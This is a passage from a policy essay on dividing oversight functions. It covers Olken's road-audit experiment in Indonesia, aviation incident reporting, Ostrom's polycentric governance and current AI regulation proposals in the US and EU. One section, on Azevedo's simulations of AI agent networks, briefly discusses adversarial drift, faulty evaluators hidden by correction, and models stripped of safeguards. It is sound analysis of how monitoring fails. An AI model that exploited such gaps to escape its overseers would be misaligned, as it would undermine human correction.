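Olken separately assigned two other treatments meant to strengthen oversight by the villagers. The building team already had to account for its spending at village meetings, but usually only 30 to 50 of about 2,500 adults came, mostly from the local elite. In some villages the researchers handed out hundreds of invitations. In others they added anonymous comment forms and had the results summarised at the meeting.

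Engineers dug core samples from the finished roads to estimate the materials used, and asked local suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. Olken compared the resulting cost estimate with what each village reported spending. Some sand and gravel is lost during any construction, so he had test roads built without corruption and calibrated the measure to show no missing spending on them. On average, 24 percent of reported spending was missing.

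Guaranteeing an audit reduced missing spending by about 8 percentage points, or roughly $700 on a typical project. An earlier version of *Monitoring Corruption* reports that this reduction was more than enough to make the audits cost-effective. The invitations raised attendance by about 40 percent and led to more open discussion of corruption, but neither the invitations nor the comment forms measurably reduced missing spending overall.

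Monitoring by villagers had some success that doesn't show in the averages. Invitations substantially reduced missing wages but not missing materials, and materials made up about three quarters of spending. Olken suggests that workers had a personal reason to watch their own pay, while each villager could leave checking the materials to others. The comment forms reduced missing spending in some cases, but only when schools distributed them. Otherwise, village leaders could steer the forms to their supporters.

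Audits did not solve the problem either. Almost 20 percent of spending was still missing in villages that knew they would be audited, perhaps because auditors mostly found faulty paperwork rather than evidence that could convict anyone. Project officials also gave more jobs to their relatives, which may have been a substitute for stealing.

The result is good evidence against relying on local participation alone, but weaker evidence for relying on central oversight alone. Prosecutions were rare, and much of the auditors' power came from announcing findings that villagers couldn't easily have collected themselves. The villagers then imposed much of the punishment. The experiment also covered only one round of road building. Auditors who return to the same villages for years have more opportunity to collude with local officials, and Olken notes that more auditing may then only move money from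 one official to another.

### Dividing the work by function

Olken's audits mixed centralised and distributed oversight, with one body gathering evidence and a community responding to it. Oversight includes at least five jobs: setting standards, collecting incident reports, evaluating particular cases, stopping harmful activity and investigating what went wrong. A government can centralise some of these and distribute the rest.

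Gaube and colleagues divide human oversight of AI partly by speed. Real-time overseers correct single outputs before they do harm. A radiologist who corrects one report, for instance, may not be able to see that the AI tool has become less accurate since last month. Systemic overseers look for patterns across many cases, often over days or weeks, and redesign or retrain the system. Compliance overseers enforce laws and contracts.

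A common standard makes evaluators' verdicts comparable, and comparing them exposed the flawed evaluator in ten days. It also lets developers meet one set of requirements instead of five. But if the standard is wrong, every evaluator that applies it will repeat the error. A central standard is therefore safer if evaluators can report problems with it and someone outside the body that wrote it checks it against outcomes.

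The case for centralisation is strongest for incident reports, because patterns in rare failures become visible only when somebody combines the reports. A defect that causes one accident per state every ten years would look like bad luck to each of 50 state offices, but a national office would see five accidents a year. In 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. A United crew had nearly made the same mistake there six weeks before, and United had warned its own pilots but not other airlines. The FAA then set up a national reporting scheme, but pilots were reluctant to confess errors to the agency that could punish them. Since 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, has collected the reports for the whole country instead.

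Evaluation benefits more from having several evaluators, provided that they use different methods or evidence. When a delay would do little harm but going ahead could be disastrous, it also makes sense to let any of several bodies order a temporary stop. A central body can then decide whether the stop should last, so that one overcautious or captured evaluator can't block a good product forever.

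Investigation is different because the regulator may be partly at fault. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates air accidents, while the FAA certifies aircraft and writes the rules. The board has been fully independent of the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, since 1975, so it can blame the FAA without blaming itself. However, its independence is limited because it relies on manufacturers and the FAA for technical help during investigations. It also can't make the FAA follow its advice. After a fire in an airliner's cargo hold in 1988, the board recommended fire detectors and extinguishers for holds of that type, but the FAA declined to require them. The FAA changed the rule only after a fire in such a hold brought down ValuJet Flight 592 in 1996, killing all 110 people aboard.

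Accountability doesn't always require dividing oversight functions among separate bodies. The US Food and Drug Administration evaluates AI medical devices, collects reports of harm in a public database and can order recalls. Rost still rates its accountability as strong, because outsiders can see the reports, advisory committees meet in public and Congress can question the agency.

### Ostrom's case for many centres

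The political scientist Elinor Ostrom gave the best-known defence of polycentric governance, in which many decision-making centres act independently but adjust to what the others do. In the 1970s she and her colleagues compared police departments in several American cities. They found no case where a large centralised department did better across their measures than smaller departments serving similar neighbourhoods.

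These departments rarely served the same residents, so the studies support dividing work more than duplicating it. The studies also support centralising some functions, because the most efficient metropolitan areas had many departments that patrolled and answered calls but few providers of radio communications and crime laboratories.

Mutual checking, which Ostrom described in her work on irrigation, is another way out of the regress. When farmers take turns drawing water from a canal, the farmer whose turn is ending wants to continue, and the next wants to start early. Both are there anyway and watch each other, so they don't need a supervisor. The Javanese labourers who checked their own wages were in a similar position. Mutual checking works less well when the watchers lose little from a fault or can't see it, as with the gravel. An irrigator notices missing water within hours, but someone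 harmed by a flawed AI model may live in another country and never learn the cause.

The usual objections to polycentric oversight are its cost and the difficulty of coordination. Every centre needs staff, expertise and legal powers, and a small one may have to rely on the company it oversees for all three. Sharing information also gets harder as the number of bodies grows. Five bodies that each deal directly with the others have 10 relationships to maintain, and 50 bodies have 1,225. A shared registry would need only 50 connections, but it would be a central point of failure. Bodies with overlapping powers can also blame one another, as Hamilton's governor and council did. Ostrom argued that institutions have to suit local conditions, and didn't regard polycentric governance as a cure for everything.

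### When correctors are scarce

Spreading oversight among many bodies doesn't help if there are too few competent people to staff them. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, simulated networks of AI agents that pass work to one another while correctors review some of it. Limiting the correctors' capacity reduced the quality of the output by 10.6 percentage points. The reduction was 3.5 points from adversarial drift in the agents, 0.8 from correlated errors, and 0.2 from differences in the agents' ability.

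Suppose an agent is right 55 percent of the time and correctors catch 65 percent of the errors in the work they review. They must then review about 85 percent of the work to raise overall accuracy to 80 percent. If they don't have the capacity to review that much, no way of arranging them will reach the target.

The small effect of correlation is an average, which is misleading about rare shared failures. In one of Azevedo's networks, two agents depend on the same source and a third combines their work. The shared source made little difference to average quality, but when it failed, the quality of the final output fell by 29 percent. The simulated agents also don't adapt to the correctors, whose skill is fixed. An opponent who searches for shared errors would make correlation matter far more. The simulation supports adding capacity where reviewers are overwhelmed, but doesn't show that independence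 is unimportant.

Azevedo also describes how good correction can delay the detection of a faulty evaluator. Suppose an evaluator is right two thirds of the time and a reviewer catches 70 percent of the mistakes, so 90 percent of final decisions are right. If the evaluator deteriorates until only half its verdicts are right, 85 percent of final decisions are still right. A manager who sees only final decisions would see a fall of 5 points when the evaluator's accuracy had fallen by 17. Azevedo calls this masking and recommends recording results both before and after correction. An approval body with a good appeals panel should therefore count the verdicts the panel reverses.

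### Amodei's plan for AI regulation

Proposals for overseeing AI differ in which functions they centralise. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a possible US law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside AI companies, a speed limit on using AI to improve AI, and pacing of the most advanced models. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, regards a general pause in AI development as infeasible and undesirable.

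According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the plan would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. They would have to assess risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents. The government or licensed private testers would examine the models, with power to block both training and release. Federal law would set a minimum standard that states could exceed. The plan would therefore centralise the minimum standard and the power to block models, but allow several evaluators.

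It builds on Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a framework published in June. The framework proposed that each frontier developer engage at least one qualified independent evaluator, who would publish a review of the company's evaluations and risk reports. The Decoder reports that developers would also have to tell an agency about serious security incidents within 15 days. To stop companies from shopping for the most lenient evaluator, the framework proposed a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies. Gujarat's experience suggests that such a system could matter a great deal, provided developers don't control the assignments.

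The speed limit would give evaluators time to find flaws in a new model before it can be used to help develop the next one, though this is useful only if somebody is looking for flaws during the wait. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that the wait would be 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, during which it may still use the model for safety and security work. Suppose evaluators initially miss a dangerous flaw and then have the same chance of finding it each day, taking 60 days on average. They would find it within 14 days 21 percent of the time, within 60 days 63 percent and within 90 days 78 percent.

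Parekh reports that the evaluators inside companies would follow the model of bank supervisors, some of whom work full time at the largest banks. Working on site can help supervisors detect problems sooner, but it can lead them to adopt the company's view. In 2009 an internal review at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its supervisors were too deferential to the banks. Rotating the evaluators and having outsiders recheck some of their work would reduce that danger.

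### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". According to VandeHei and Allen, he argued that large companies, especially those that sell a single family of models, can absorb the fixed costs of such rules, but that the rules would not work for the many small custom models businesses use.

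The argument about fixed costs is generally sound. A $50 million compliance bill is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, but half of revenue for one that earns $100 million. However, a law limited to the frontier would spare most small custom models, so the objection applies mainly to challengers approaching the frontier, or if lawmakers later lower the threshold. Exempting small models also carries risks. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about these models too, particularly ones that people can download and strip of their safeguards.

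By Carpenter and Moss's test, nobody has yet shown capture, because Congress hasn't passed the law and policy hasn't shifted towards the industry's interest. A company can also sincerely want a rule that happens to benefit it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledged in September that Anthropic's support for regulation had drawn this accusation before. The charge is still a good reason to look at who would write the details, because companies would have reason to lobby over the threshold for the law, the licences for testers and the method of assigning them.

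Other critics worry that the industry would have too much control over its own regulation. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but asks whether the industry should police itself, noting that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. Sacks, by contrast, has argued that safety is up to the developers, according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. If Sacks is worried about capture, this is an odd remedy, because it lets developers set and apply their own standard.

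### Brussels and the member states

The European Union already divides this work by type of AI. Under its AI Act, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. It can demand information and evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to evaluate it. The Commission can fine the developer or order it to restrict or withdraw the model. These enforcement powers took effect in August 2026. National authorities supervise most high-risk uses, such as AI that screens job applicants. Gaube and colleagues note that the Act also requires that people oversee such high-risk systems while they are in use.

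Few national authorities could afford the staff to examine the most advanced models, so centralising that work makes sense. Centralising it also puts evaluation, enforcement and much of the investigation in one institution. Outside checks include a panel of independent scientists, which can alert the AI Office to a risk it has missed, and the EU's Court of Justice, where developers can challenge fines. As with other appeals, the court is more likely to hear claims that the Commission was too strict than claims that it was too lenient.

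For high-risk systems, the Act lets national authorities act locally and settles disputes centrally. If one country's authority restricts a dangerous system, it notifies the other countries and the Commission. If nobody objects within three months, the Act treats the restriction as justified and the other countries have to respond too. If somebody objects, the Commission decides. One authority can therefore start a correction across 27 countries, but a mistaken or captured authority can't easily impose its view on the rest. The procedure still depends on authorities having enough staff to notice a problem.

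The EU may centralise its oversight of AI further. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the main rules for high-risk systems and giving the AI Office more of the supervision, including supervision of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Giving the AI Office this larger role would spare companies from dealing with many authorities, but an error by the office would affect more systems.

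### Washington and the states

The United States has no equivalent federal regulator. California and New York require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and information about their models' capabilities and risks, according to Anthropic. California also collects reports of critical safety incidents. AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay on pacing, VandeHei and Allen found that no new laws or real enforcement had followed.

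| Function | Amodei's plan | EU, general-purpose models | EU, high-risk systems | US, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting standards | Federal minimum, which states may exceed | EU law and a code of practice | EU law and common technical standards | State laws and voluntary commitments |
| Collecting incident reports | Mandatory disclosure | AI Office | National authorities | State agencies |
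| Evaluating | Government or licensed testers, and evaluators inside companies | Developers, with checks by the AI Office | Developers or outside assessors | Developers and evaluators they invite |
| Stopping | Government or licensed testers | Commission | National authorities, with the Commission settling disputes | Mostly developers |
| Investigating | No separate body among the five principles | AI Office | National authorities | State enforcement of state laws |

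The main dispute over AI regulation in the United States is whether federal law should override state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal those laws, but Congress could override them. If federal rules barred states from setting stricter ones, companies would have one standard to meet, and a flaw in it would apply nationwide until Congress or a federal agency fixed it. If federal rules set only a minimum, any state could respond to a flaw without waiting for the federal government.

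A floor has a drawback similar to that of a unanimous rule. A company that wants to sell the same model everywhere has to satisfy the strictest state, so one badly designed state law can restrict a good model throughout the country. Fifty sets of reporting rules would also scatter the information an overseer needs to notice rare failures. Congress could reduce both problems by requiring companies to send all incident reports to one national body while leaving states free to set stricter limits.

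Congress may soon revisit the question. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that AI legislation has largely stalled, but that Democrats, whose leaders support a bill, will take control of both houses in January 2027. They may still face opposition from the White House.
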